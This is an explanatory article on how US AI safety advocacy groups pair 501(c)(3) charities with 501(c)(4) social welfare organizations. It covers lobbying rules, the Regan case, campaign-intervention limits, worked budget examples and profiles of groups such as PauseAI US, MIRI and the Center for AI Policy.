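# Paired 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) organizations in US AI safety advocacy

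## Charities, social welfare organizations and why a group would use both

Suppose an AI safety charity publishes a study finding that developers' own tests miss dangerous behavior in their models. A month later, another organization with a similar name asks Congress to pass a bill, based on the study, that would require outside testing. The two share a purpose and perhaps an office, but they are legally separate nonprofits with different rules.

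The example is invented, but several US groups that work on AI safety (the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems) do operate this way, including the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund. The organization that publishes research is a charity, exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. The one that lobbies is a social welfare organization, exempt under section 501(c)(4), or a "(c)(4)" for short. The two form a pair, and each is the other's affiliate. The charities in these pairs are public charities rather than private foundations, which also fall under section 501(c)(3) but face stricter rules.

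### What the two forms allow

Neither type of organization pays federal income tax on income from its exempt work. They differ in what they may do and in the benefits their donors receive.

A charity must operate exclusively for purposes such as scientific, educational or religious work, and none of its net earnings may go to a private individual. Attempts to influence legislation may form "no substantial part" of its activities, and it may not take part in a campaign for or against any candidate for public office. A (c)(4) must operate "exclusively for the promotion of social welfare", but the IRS, the federal tax agency, interprets this loosely. Under its Revenue Ruling 81-95, a (c)(4) qualifies if it is primarily engaged in promoting social welfare, so it may also carry on some other activities.

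| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare organization, 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from donors | Deductible from the donor's taxable income | Not deductible as charitable gifts |
| Research and education | Yes | Yes |
| Lobbying | Yes, but not as a substantial part of its activities | Yes, without limit, in pursuit of its purpose |
| Campaign intervention | None | Yes, but not as its primary activity |

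The deduction lets a donor give more to a charity than to a (c)(4) at the same after-tax cost. Leaving aside the floors and ceilings on charitable deductions, a donor with a marginal tax rate of 24 percent can give the charity $10,000 at a cost of $7,600, because the deduction cuts her tax bill by $2,400. A gift to the (c)(4) at the same cost would be only $7,600. A company can sometimes deduct a payment to either form as a business expense, according to an IRS chart, *Common Tax Law Restrictions on Activities of Exempt Organizations*.

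A 501(c)(4) can publish the same studies as a charity, do some campaign work and lobby without limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal...* (2024) lists no cap on its lobbying. A group would keep a charity as well so that donors can deduct what they give for research and other work that isn't lobbying. They would lose that deduction if the group did everything through a (c)(4). With only a charity, the group would have to restrict its lobbying.

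### Lobbying and education

The tax definition of lobbying is much narrower than the everyday one, which covers almost any attempt to change policy. Most of an AI policy group's daily work can fall outside the tax definition. *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a Treasury regulation in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), defines the terms in detail for charities that have made the 501(h) election. That election replaces the vague word "substantial" with fixed spending ceilings.

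Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator or a legislator's staff that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. For example, a policy analyst who emails a Senate aide to say that the senator should vote for the outside-testing bill is lobbying directly. A message to an executive branch official also counts if the official may help formulate the legislation and the main purpose of the message is to influence it. A specific proposal that the organization supports or opposes counts as legislation even if it isn't a pending bill.

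Grassroots lobbying is addressed to the public. It must again refer to specific legislation and reflect a view on it, but it must also encourage the recipient to act. An email to 50,000 subscribers that asks them to call their senators about the testing bill meets all three conditions. A message supporting the bill also meets them if it supplies a legislator's phone number or a petition to sign, or even if it only names the senators who are undecided or who sit on the committee that will consider the bill.

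Education, which the regulation calls "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", is not lobbying. It can take a side, but it must contain a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to reach their own conclusion, and the organization may not direct it only toward people interested in one side of the issue. A report concluding that Congress should require outside tests of AI models could qualify if it compares testing methods and sets out the evidence for and against each, but not if it offers only unsupported opinion.

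Small changes can move a text from one category to another. Imagine that a charity's newsletter, which goes mostly to nonmembers, carries an article in favor of the testing bill:

- If the article asks nothing of readers and names no undecided or opposed legislators, it is not grassroots lobbying, however warmly it praises the bill.
- If it adds the names of undecided senators, it becomes grassroots lobbying, unless it is full and fair enough to count as education.
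- If it tells readers to contact those senators, it is grassroots lobbying even when the analysis is impeccable.

A paid mass media advertisement is presumed to be grassroots lobbying, even without a call to action, if it runs within two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill, mentions the bill and reflects a view on its general subject. The organization can rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs such advertisements or that the timing was unrelated to the vote.

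Most work with government agencies does not count as lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, a group sends an agency detailed proposals for rules to implement a new licensing law. The letter is not lobbying because the agency only implements legislation, which Congress or a state legislature makes. By the same reasoning, an AI safety charity could send a federal agency a full draft of rules for reporting dangerous incidents under an existing statute and count none of the cost as lobbying.

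Technical standards get similar treatment. The regulation describes an organization that writes safety standards for electrical wiring and sells them to the public. Electricians use them widely, and several states later write them into law. Preparing the standards is not lobbying, because the primary purpose is public safety and the profession uses them independently of any legislation. Money the organization spends on persuading state legislators to adopt them is direct lobbying. A charity that develops a test for dangerous capabilities in AI models would seem to be in much the same position, as long as developers use the test.

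Whether testimony counts as lobbying depends on who asked for it. If a charity's staff testify to a committee against a pending bill on their own initiative, they are lobbying directly, though press coverage does not turn the testimony into grassroots lobbying. A reply to a committee's written request for technical advice falls under a separate exception. If a state puts an AI measure on the ballot, the voters count as the legislature, so a leaflet urging them to vote yes is direct lobbying.

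In the opening case, the (c)(4)'s request to Congress is direct lobbying, and the charity's study is education if it meets the standard of fairness. The study does not become direct lobbying by the charity when the (c)(4) uses it in meetings with legislators. Later use can reclassify research only as grassroots lobbying, and only in some cases where someone attaches an appeal to the public.

### The Supreme Court and the paired form

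The leading case on pairs concerns Taxation With Representation of Washington (TWR), a group that lobbied on tax policy. TWR was formed to take over the work of a (c)(4) that lobbied and a charity that published a journal and brought lawsuits. It applied for charity status for the combined operation. The IRS refused because lobbying seemed likely to be a substantial part of its work, and TWR sued.

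TWR was free to lobby, and it could have raised deductible gifts for the journal and the lawsuits by going back to two organizations. But it wanted to spend deductible gifts on substantial lobbying, and it argued that the Constitution entitled it to do so. A federal appeals court agreed in part. In May 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*, in an opinion by Justice William Rehnquist.

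TWR based its free-speech argument on a principle the Court accepts, that government may not deny people a benefit because they exercise a constitutional right. In 1958 the Court had applied that principle against California, which denied a property tax exemption to anyone who would not declare that he did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government. TWR said the lobbying limit worked the same way. The Court disagreed, because TWR could still receive deductible gifts for everything except lobbying and could still lobby with other money. Rehnquist wrote that Congress "has merely refused to pay for the lobbying out of public moneys." The Court's reasoning depends on treating a tax deduction as public spending. In the example of the $10,000 gift, the public in effect contributes $2,400, and Congress may decide what that money is for.

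TWR also argued that it was treated unequally, because veterans' organizations may lobby without limit and still receive deductible gifts. The appeals court had agreed. The Supreme Court answered that Congress may subsidize some speakers and not others if it has a rational reason, and that rewarding veterans for their service is one. The result would be different if Congress used subsidies to suppress particular ideas. A law that withdrew the deduction only from groups that favor regulating AI would therefore raise a question that *Regan* does not settle.

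TWR claimed that charities could serve their purposes better if they lobbied more. Rehnquist, writing for the Court, allowed that this "may well be true" but left it to Congress to judge whether the benefit was worth the public's money. When Congress debated the limit on lobbying in 1934, it had apparently worried that organizations would use deductible gifts to lobby for their members' private interests.

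The Court observed that TWR could return to its old structure, with a charity for non-lobbying work and a (c)(4) for lobbying, provided that the charity did not subsidize the (c)(4). Some who filed briefs feared that the IRS would make this impossible in practice. The Court replied in a footnote that the IRS "apparently" requires only that the two groups be separate corporations and keep records good enough to show that deductible gifts do not pay for lobbying. It thought this "not unduly burdensome". The footnote describes the agency's practice as the Court understood it in 1983, so it is not a full guide to when the IRS treats affiliates as separate.

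Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, agreed with the result, but only because a charity can lobby through a (c)(4) affiliate. Without that option, he argued, the limit on lobbying would unconstitutionally penalize charities for speech that the First Amendment protects. Suppose a charity with a budget of $2 million spends $400,000 on lobbying, and the IRS judges that amount substantial. The charity loses its 501(c)(3) status, and with it the deduction on the full $2 million rather than just the $400,000. If it instead moves the lobbying to a (c)(4) affiliate and pays for it with nondeductible gifts, it keeps the deduction on the other $1.6 million.

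On Blackmun's reasoning, the Constitution bars the IRS from doing much to obstruct a charity's lobbying through a (c)(4) affiliate. He named two restrictions that he would find unconstitutional. One would limit the charity's control over its affiliate's lobbying, since letting someone outside a speaker's control speak for him does little to make up for silencing him. The other would stop the (c)(4) from lobbying openly on the charity's behalf. Three of the nine Justices held these views, and the majority opinion does not adopt them. The concurrence gives some support to a group that wants its charity to direct its (c)(4)'s lobbying closely, but it is not a holding of the Court.

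Under *Regan*, deductible money must not pay for substantial lobbying. A charity may still do some lobbying of its own, and affiliates may agree with each other and be open about their connection. If the charity in the opening case lends the (c)(4) its researchers for a month of meetings in Congress without billing for their time, deductible gifts have paid for lobbying, just as if the charity had written a check. The charity gives the same kind of subsidy whenever it lets the (c)(4) use its money, staff time or property without paying a full share.

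### The ban on campaign intervention

Charities may not engage in any campaign intervention, which means supporting or opposing a candidate for public office. An AI safety charity may not endorse a Senate candidate for favoring outside testing, even in one sentence of a newsletter. Its (c)(4) affiliate may, but campaign work does not count as promoting social welfare, so it must remain a secondary activity. The IRS has ruled that an organization whose primary activity is rating candidates does not qualify as a (c)(4). If a charity asks the public to write to senators about a cabinet nominee, however, the appeal counts as grassroots lobbying under the lobbying regulation rather than campaign intervention.

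The ban is still in force, although news coverage in 2025 and 2026 may have suggested otherwise. Any confusion comes from a lawsuit, *National Religious Broadcasters v. Bessent*, whose history appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement...* (2026). Two churches and two religious nonprofits sued in August 2024 to overturn the ban, often called the Johnson Amendment after Lyndon Johnson, who proposed it as a senator. The government at first defended the ban, relying on *Regan*, but under the new administration it joined the plaintiffs in asking for an agreed order that would have stopped the IRS from enforcing the ban against the two churches. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case on March 31, 2026, holding that it had no jurisdiction to restrain the enforcement of tax law in this way. It did not decide whether the ban is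 constitutional.

The plaintiffs appealed. The appeal concerns whether the lower court should have dismissed the case, not whether the ban is valid. In September 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court that it largely agreed with the plaintiffs (Accounting Today, *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case*, 2026). The appeal was still pending at the end of that month, according to *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case* (da Silva, 2026), which the lead plaintiff published.

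The Treasury Department and the IRS have announced plans for new guidance, but only on how the ban applies to religious organizations. In *Religious Organizations and Political Activity* (2026), the law firm Holtzman Vogel advises even churches that the existing rules apply in full until that guidance appears. A secular research charity has even less reason to expect relief, since the proposed order covered two churches and the planned guidance concerns houses of worship.

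A bill called the Free Speech Fairness Act would go further by letting any charity make statements about candidates in the ordinary course of its work, if the extra cost were trivial. Members have introduced it repeatedly since the 114th Congress (2015–2016), but it has not become law.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the IRS investigated 205 charities for alleged campaign activity in fiscal years 2010 through 2017, or about 26 a year nationwide. An AI safety charity that endorsed a candidate might well escape notice, but it would risk its tax exemption and its donors' deductions.

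## Choosing one organization or two

A group that plans to lobby can be a charity or a (c)(4), or it can start as one and add the other later. Either order produces the same pair, but the group faces different problems depending on which organization it forms first.

| | Charity alone | (c)(4) alone | Charity first, (c)(4) added | (c)(4) first, charity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Up to the 501(h) ceiling, if it makes the election | No limit | Charity up to its ceiling, (c)(4) without limit | Same as charity first |
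| Elections | Nothing | Campaign work as a secondary activity | (c)(4) only | (c)(4) only |
| Deductible gifts | All gifts | None | Gifts to the charity | Gifts to the charity, once it exists |
| Foundation grants | Yes, if not earmarked for lobbying | Rare, and only for charitable projects | Mostly to the charity | Mostly to the charity, once it exists |
| Running costs | One board and one set of books, plus lobbying records | One board and one set of books | Two of each, plus the cost of keeping them apart | Same as charity first |
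| Main danger | Losing its status through too much lobbying | Too few donors who will forgo a deduction | Adding the (c)(4) too late | Waiting for the IRS to approve the charity |

The row on foundation grants shows an important difference. A private foundation pays a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, but it can give a public charity money for general support, and the charity may spend some of that on lobbying within its own limit. With a (c)(4), the foundation has to restrict the grant to a charitable project and monitor how the money is spent, which few foundations do. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that most donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants) and corporate matching programs cannot give significant sums to (c)(4)s.

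Besides endorsing candidates, a (c)(4) can give to super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. The (c)(4) usually need not name its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action, an AI safety (c)(4), has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs in this way, and notes that the same group wants AI companies to be more transparent. Some donors will value the anonymity, but a group that asks others to be open should expect criticism for keeping its donors secret.

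### A group with $1 million

Suppose a group has a budget of $1 million and wants to spend $400,000 of it on lobbying and $600,000 on research and education. If it is a charity that has made the 501(h) election, its ceiling depends on what it spends on its exempt purposes. The statute allows 20 percent of the first $500,000, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. If the whole budget counts, the group's ceiling is:

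20% × $500,000 + 15% × $500,000 = $100,000 + $75,000 = $175,000

Only a quarter of that, $43,750, may go to grassroots lobbying. The group therefore cannot carry out its plan as a charity. The table below compares its choices, assuming every donor has a marginal tax rate of 24 percent and can fully deduct gifts to a charity.

| Choice | Lobbying | Other work | Donors' cost after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
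| Stay a charity and cut lobbying | $175,000 | $825,000 | $760,000 |
| Become a (c)(4) | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Split into a $600,000 charity and a $400,000 (c)(4) | $400,000 | $600,000 | $856,000 |
| Split into a $735,000 charity and a $265,000 (c)(4) | $400,000 | $600,000 | $824,000 |

If the group stays a charity, it gives up $225,000 of lobbying, more than half of what it planned. It should first check how much of the $400,000 meets the narrow tax definition of lobbying, which excludes comments on agency rules and general briefings on AI risks. It may already be under the ceiling. It can also spend the $225,000 on more of this excluded work.

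As a (c)(4), the group can lobby as planned, but its donors lose the deduction on the $600,000 of research and education as well, so they may give less. If they give only the $760,000 that a fully deductible budget would have cost them, the group has $360,000 left for everything else after spending $400,000 on lobbying.

In a simple split, deductible donations fund the charity's research and the (c)(4) does all the lobbying. This is the easiest version to explain to donors, but it leaves the charity's own lobbying allowance unused. A charity that spends $735,000 may devote about $135,000 of it to lobbying, so the (c)(4) needs only $265,000 to bring the total to $400,000. Using the allowance helps a group that has trouble raising nondeductible money, but both organizations then lobby, and the charity has to track its lobbying closely because it is at its limit.

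With either split, the group can no longer move money freely to where it is needed. Suppose donors give $800,000 to the charity and $200,000 to the (c)(4). The charity can then spend at most $145,000 on lobbying, so the pair can spend at most $345,000. A single (c)(4) with $1 million could spend all of it on lobbying.

A second organization also adds costs, because it needs its own board, accounts, annual return and legal advice. Compared with a single (c)(4), the $600,000 charity saves its donors $144,000 in tax. If the second organization costs $50,000 a year (an assumed figure that a group can replace with its own quotes), the pair has more money left than a single (c)(4) would, provided that donors pass the saving on in larger gifts. At the same cost and tax rate, a charity that raises less than about $208,000 a year doesn't save donors enough tax to cover that cost. A very small group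 would need another reason to form a pair, such as access to a foundation that gives only to charities.

### How much the deduction is worth

The 24 percent rate is a simplification. Since the start of 2026, donors who itemize can deduct only the part of their yearly charitable gifts that exceeds 0.5 percent of their adjusted gross income. For those in the top bracket, the deduction now saves at most 35 cents per dollar.

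*Stop donating to AI safety research* gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity. Her first $25,000 is not deductible, and she saves 35 percent of the other $975,000 in tax, so the gift costs her $658,750. By the same arithmetic, giving $600,000 to a charity and $400,000 to its (c)(4) affiliate would cost her $798,750, and giving it all to a (c)(4) would cost the full $1 million.

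The other donor is an engineer with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000. That is exactly 0.5 percent of his income, so if he makes no other charitable gifts, he saves nothing by choosing a charity. These figures are for federal tax and cash gifts. State taxes can make the deduction worth more, and according to the post, its arithmetic does not hold for gifts of stock.

A group should therefore consider who its donors are before it pays for a second organization. If most of its money comes from high earners making small gifts, it loses little by operating only as a (c)(4). If it depends on foundations, or on a few people who give away a large share of their income, a (c)(3) is worth much more to it.

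The post concludes that donors who care about AI safety should shift their giving toward (c)(4)s. One commenter replied that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than the one between (c)(3)s and (c)(4)s, since several charities also do advocacy. The commenter seems right about the choice of form. A group that wants to change public opinion about AI can do nearly all of its work as a charity and needs a (c)(4) only to lobby heavily or take part in elections.

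### Section 504

Under section 504 of the tax code, a charity that loses its 501(c)(3) status for lobbying too much or intervening in a political campaign can never qualify as a 501(c)(4). It would generally have to pay tax on its income like an ordinary corporation, and its donors could no longer deduct their gifts.

Without this rule, a charity could build up a large fund from deductible gifts, deliberately exceed its lobbying limit and then spend the whole fund on lobbying as a (c)(4). Section 504 also directs the Treasury to write rules to stop the people who run a charity from getting around this rule by transferring its assets to a (c)(4) they control.

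The 501(h) election gives charities a good deal of protection when they lobby. A charity that exceeds its lobbying ceiling in one year owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, but it loses its exemption only if its lobbying spending normally exceeds 150 percent of the ceiling, which the IRS judges over four years. For a charity that spends $1 million a year, the ceiling is $175,000, and 150 percent of that is $262,500.

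- If it spends $100,000 on lobbying for three years and $400,000 in the fourth, when Congress takes up a major AI bill, its average is $175,000. It owes $56,250 in tax for the fourth year and keeps its status.
- If it spends $400,000 every year, its average is far above $262,500. It loses its exemption, and section 504 closes off the (c)(4) form for good.

If a charity has not made the 501(h) election, the IRS can find that its lobbying was "substantial" in just one year. The IRS can also consider volunteers' unpaid work, whereas the 501(h) ceilings apply only to spending.

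A group that starts as a charity is therefore better off forming its (c)(4) while it is still within its lobbying limit, because section 504 does not stop a charity in good standing from founding an affiliate. No similar rule restricts a (c)(4), which may found a charity however much it has lobbied, although the new charity must meet the usual tests and convince the IRS that it does.

### Two groups that are charities

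PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3) that wants an international pause on the development of the most advanced AI, shows how much lobbying a charity may openly take on. It names lobbying as one of its two main areas of work, alongside building a grassroots movement. Publishing this would be risky for a charity under the vague "substantial part" test, but could be quite safe with the 501(h) election, depending on how much the charity spends on lobbying.

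A charity that spends $500,000 a year may spend up to $100,000 of it on lobbying, including no more than $25,000 on grassroots lobbying. Volunteers' calls to Congress don't use up any of this allowance, because their time is unpaid. Only the money spent on prompting and organizing the calls counts, including staff pay. In one appeal, PauseAI US sought $10,000 for two years of software to manage supporters' calls about votes on legislation. Even if all of it counted as grassroots lobbying, it would use only a fifth of the $25,000 allowance each year. A group that relies on volunteers can therefore do much more lobbying within a charity's limits than one that hires professional lobbyists.

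Before it had its own tax exemption, PauseAI US raised money through Manifund, a funding platform that acted as its fiscal sponsor (a charity that accepts deductible gifts on behalf of a project). PauseAI US told its donors that it stopped using Manifund once it had its own 501(c)(3) status, and moved to other platforms to save on fees. A new group can use a sponsor to test whether it can attract deductible gifts before it pays to set up its own charity. During the sponsorship, the project's lobbying counts against the sponsor's limit, so the sponsor may want a say in it.

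The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, worked for many years on the technical problem of aligning AI with human values, then turned to warning the public and policymakers. It describes itself as a 501(c)(3) that does research and public outreach. MIRI staff have said that this status limits how much of the budget, including salaries, can go to policy work. They said they did the policy work they could within that limit and gave technical advice to allied organizations rather than start a policy division. They also regarded dealing directly with policymakers as far outside their expertise, a problem that changing tax status would not solve.

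On its website, MIRI asks visitors to contact their representatives and press for an international pause on frontier AI development. This appeal may not count as grassroots lobbying, which must refer to specific legislation. Under the lobbying regulation, a treaty becomes legislation only once the President's representative begins to negotiate it with other countries. As long as the pause is a general aim rather than a bill or a treaty under negotiation, MIRI can probably urge people to call Congress about it without using any of its lobbying allowance.

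### Groups that chose the (c)(4) form

ControlAI also wants to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), but it campaigns for laws prohibiting it. ControlAI's *About Us* describes a nonprofit company limited by guarantee in the United Kingdom and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, but mentions no US charity.

ControlAI gives no reason for the choice either, but its work suggests one. It says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff and helped people send their representatives over 195,000 messages in support of such legislation. A charity that paid for a campaign on that scale could soon reach its limit on grassroots lobbying spending. ControlAI also does not need small deductible gifts, because it accepts only donations of $100,000 or more, according to the forum post.

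The Secure AI Project is a younger group in San Francisco that promotes AI safety laws in state and federal legislatures. It wants laws that require large developers to publish their safety protocols and that protect whistleblowers. According to Siviq's *Secure AI Project*, a profile built from the group's tax filings, it is a 501(c)(4) that raised $195,025 in 2024 and spent nothing. Its chief executive, Nicholas Beckstead, worked full time without pay.

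The group's return lists no controlled entity, which is consistent with a (c)(4) that operates alone but does not prove it. A sister charity run by the same people would not be an entity that the (c)(4) controls, and the short version of Form 990 that the group filed has no schedule for listing one. The filing data also include Schedule A, which charities normally use to show broad public support. That is odd for a (c)(4), but the exemption type marked on the return matches Siviq's label, so the schedule may be a preparer's mistake. The return does not give a reason for choosing (c)(4) status, but the group's stated purpose is to get particular kinds of laws passed, so a charity's limit on lobbying would probably have been a serious constraint.

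### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which began work in Washington in June 2023, gave the clearest reasons for being a (c)(4). Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in May 2025 that the status let it directly advocate for particular laws and candidates. It did both, drafting a model bill that would require audits of the most advanced AI systems, holding 406 meetings with congressional offices and endorsing two candidates for Congress. On its donation page, CAIP tells donors that (c)(4) status gives it "a bigger influence on policy" but that they cannot deduct their gifts.

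A charity could have done some of CAIP's work, but not the endorsements. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, and a charity of that size may spend up to $230,000 on lobbying. Two of CAIP's ten staff were lobbyists. Nearly all the money went on staff, so two average employees would have cost roughly $300,000, which is over the limit. Meetings that only explained AI risks would not have counted toward the limit, but time spent preparing the model bill for Congress probably would have. A paired charity could have taken over the weekly newsletter, the podcast and most of the research papers, and paid for them with tax-deductible gifts.

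In May 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was setting up a 501(c)(3) partner. A private donor had already pledged to support it, but Green-Lowe reported that "indefinite delays at the IRS" were holding up the money. By then CAIP had only about $150,000 in cash, just over a month's expenses. It stopped most of its operations in June for lack of funding and laid off most of its staff. CAIP estimates that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

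The shortage of nondeductible money was only one reason for this. CAIP was also a (c)(4) in 2024, when, by Green-Lowe's account, several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call. He attributed the change mainly to a loss of reputation among funders. Those who turned CAIP down in 2025 told him that they saw better opportunities, that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety, or that others had told them CAIP was not worth funding. A former employee also cited hasty hiring and disagreements about direction. Still, a group that starts as a (c)(4) and expects to need a charity should apply for one while it has many months of cash left, and not count on the charity's first gifts to pay next month's salaries.

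### The AI Policy Network and its charity

The AI Policy Network looks at first like another (c)(4) without a paired (c)(3). Its *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in July, names seven lobbyists, two of them former members of Congress. The lobbyists worked on bills including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the Chip Security Act.

But the network has a sister charity with a different name, the AI Policy Institute, which conducts opinion polls and policy research. Daniel Colson is the founder and executive director of both. Jeffrey Starr, who signed the network's lobbying report, is the institute's chief operating officer. The two count as a pair because they share leaders and a field of work.

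The charity is itself a substantial organization. In a fundraising appeal, the AI Policy Institute says that it spent $1.12 million in 2025 and has a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026. It had received about $2.3 million over the previous 12 months, most of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major AI safety funder. The institute describes its contact with lawmakers as education. It also labels these sums "C3" money, which suggests that its managers have a separate (c)(4) budget in mind. Readers can check Schedule R of Form 990, which covers related organizations, to see whether the same people legally control both organizations or only hold senior jobs in each.

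## Setting up and governing the second organization

Forming a second nonprofit is mostly paperwork and costs a few hundred dollars in federal fees. The board of the existing organization can vote to create it, or people connected with that organization can create it themselves. Deciding who will control it takes more thought, because close control keeps the two organizations working toward the same end but can give the IRS or a court more reason to treat them as one.

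### The steps in order

The steps for setting up a charity and a (c)(4) are nearly the same. The order here follows Schadler and Ratliff's (2024) checklist in *The Connection*, a legal guide from the advocacy association Alliance for Justice.

1. **Incorporate.** The founders file articles of incorporation with a state, usually the one where the organization will do most of its work. A (c)(4) can also be an unincorporated association, but incorporation limits the liability of its directors and officers. A charity's articles must confine it to charitable purposes and dedicate any assets left at its closure to such purposes.
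2. **Write bylaws.** These say who chooses the directors, so the founders should settle the design of the board first. Copying most of the existing organization's bylaws spares everyone from learning two sets of procedures.
3. **Hold the first board meeting.** The directors elect officers, adopt the bylaws and a conflict-of-interest policy, and authorize someone to open accounts and sign contracts.
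4. **Get a tax number.** The IRS issues an Employer Identification Number online. The new organization cannot use its affiliate's number.
5. **Open a bank account** and decide who will keep the books and file the annual return.
6. **File with the IRS**, as set out in the table below.
7. **Register with the states.** The organization may need to apply for exemption from state taxes, and many states require it to register before it asks their residents for money.
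8. **Sign a cost-sharing agreement** with the affiliate before the two share any staff or space.

| Federal filing | Charity | (c)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of formation | None | Form 8976, $50, within 60 days |
| Application for exemption | Form 1023, $600 (or Form 1023-EZ, $275, for small charities) | Form 1024-A, $600, optional |
| Last date for an exemption letter to reach back to formation | 27 months after the month of formation | The same, if it applies |
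| Annual return | A version of Form 990 | A version of Form 990 |

The application fees come from the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) and took effect on December 29, 2025. Applicants pay online, so they don't need Form 8718, a payment form that Schadler and Ratliff's checklist still includes.

A (c)(4) can start work without the IRS's approval. It only has to notify the IRS on Form 8976, which it has had to file through Pay.gov, the government's payment site, since March 2026. The form requires little more than the organization's name, address, tax number, date of formation and purpose. The penalty for filing late is $20 a day, up to $5,000, according to the IRS's *Requirement for Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. The IRS acknowledges the notice but does not rule on whether the organization qualifies. Inside Political Law's *501c4 social welfare organizations must provide notice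 to the IRS* (2016) notes that outsiders cannot inspect the form.

A (c)(4) that wants an IRS ruling on its status has to file Form 1024-A. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 1024-A* list the benefits of a ruling, which include public recognition, nonprofit mailing privileges and possible exemption from some state taxes. The organization must describe its past, present and planned activities in detail, and the application becomes public if the IRS approves it. The ruling may be worth the $600 fee to a (c)(4) that expects opponents to challenge its status, but one funded by a few donors who know it well may not need it.

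Unlike a new 501(c)(4), a new charity must, with few exceptions, apply to the IRS for recognition of its exemption. If it applies within the 27-month deadline and the IRS approves, the exemption covers the whole period since its formation, so gifts it received while waiting are deductible. Many donors will still wait for the decision, and few foundations will risk giving before it. An applicant can ask the IRS to speed up its review if a grant is pending and losing it might threaten the applicant's operations. The Center for AI Policy was in a similar position in May 2025, when a pledged gift depended on approval of its new charity. The IRS can refuse such a request, and granting it does not guarantee a quick decision.

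Suppose a group incorporates a (c)(4) on January 4, 2027, and uses the calendar year for its accounts:

- It must file Form 8976 by March 5, 2027. If it is 100 days late, it owes $2,000, and after 250 days it owes the maximum of $5,000.
- Its first annual return is due on May 15, 2028, even if it has an application pending.
- It has until April 30, 2029, to file Form 1024-A if it wants a letter that recognizes its exemption from the start. If it files later, the letter will cover only the period from the filing date.

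A small organization with no paid staff can easily forget to file its annual return. If it misses three in a row, it automatically loses its exemption and has to file Form 1024-A to get it back, even if it never filed that form before.

### When the IRS treats the two as separate

Separate articles of incorporation are not enough to keep a (c)(4)'s lobbying from counting as the charity's. The fullest account of what else the IRS looks for is a training text from 2000 by two members of its staff, Thomas and Kindell, in *Affiliations Among Political, Lobbying and Educational Organizations*. They say that the IRS will recognize a charity's (c)(4) subsidiary as separate under four conditions:

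1. The (c)(4) is separately organized.
2. It keeps its own records and bank accounts.
3. If the two share paid officers, directors or employees, they divide those people's time according to the work done for each.
4. They reasonably divide the cost of any other goods, services and facilities that they share.

In a footnote in *Regan*, the Supreme Court mentioned only separate incorporation and adequate records. Thomas and Kindell describe in more detail what the records must show. Neither they nor the Court requires the two organizations to have different directors, so a pair can meet all four conditions with the same people on both boards.

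If a pair fails them, the IRS may attribute the (c)(4)'s activities to the charity, especially if the charity has subsidized the (c)(4). In the earlier example of a $600,000 charity and a $400,000 (c)(4), the IRS would count all of the (c)(4)'s lobbying against the charity's ceiling, and the charity would lose its exemption if this happened every year. Attributing campaign work to the charity would be worse, because charities aren't allowed to do any.

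The four conditions rest on a doctrine from business tax law. In *Moline Properties v. Commissioner* (1943), the Supreme Court rejected a taxpayer's request to disregard, for tax purposes, a corporation he wholly owned. Someone who creates a corporation for a valid business purpose, or whose corporation goes on to do business, must accept it as a separate taxpayer. Courts apply the same rule when the IRS tries to disregard a corporation, which usually favors the organization when it is a nonprofit. The doctrine has exceptions for shams and agents.

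A sham is a corporation that someone forms only to avoid tax and that does no substantial business. For a nonprofit, "business" means the activity that its section of the tax code permits. A (c)(4) that raises money and lobbies for an AI testing bill is therefore doing business, even if it sells nothing. One that exists only on paper, while the charity's staff do all the lobbying in the charity's name, would have little evidence of doing business.

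The exception for agents is also narrow. The Court did not want taxpayers to call a corporation an agent after the fact to lower their tax bill. In *National Carbide* (1949), it asked whether the corporation acted in the principal's name, bound the principal by its actions and handed over the money it received. In *Bollinger* (1988), it accepted that a corporation held an asset as its shareholders' agent because they had a written agreement from the outset and the corporation presented itself as an agent in all its dealings with outsiders. A (c)(4) that signs its own contracts, keeps its own gifts and makes its own decisions does not resemble such an agent.

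The law is less clear on how a (c)(4) would be treated if it followed Justice Blackmun's suggestion in *Regan* and lobbied expressly on its charity's behalf. The more plainly it spoke for the charity, the more it would resemble the charity's agent, and none of the cases Thomas and Kindell cite settles how far it could go. A (c)(4) is safer lobbying in its own name and saying openly that the charity is its affiliate.

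IRS lawyers have sometimes stated the test more loosely, asking whether the subsidiary is a "mere arm, agent, instrumentality, or integral part" of the charity. In a 1968 memorandum, which Schadler and Ratliff quote, they said a business subsidiary's activities should be attributed to its parent only if the evidence "clearly shows" that the subsidiary is a guise for the parent's legislative work, or if the IRS can prove that it is the parent's arm or agent. This standard is demanding, but these memoranda are internal advice.

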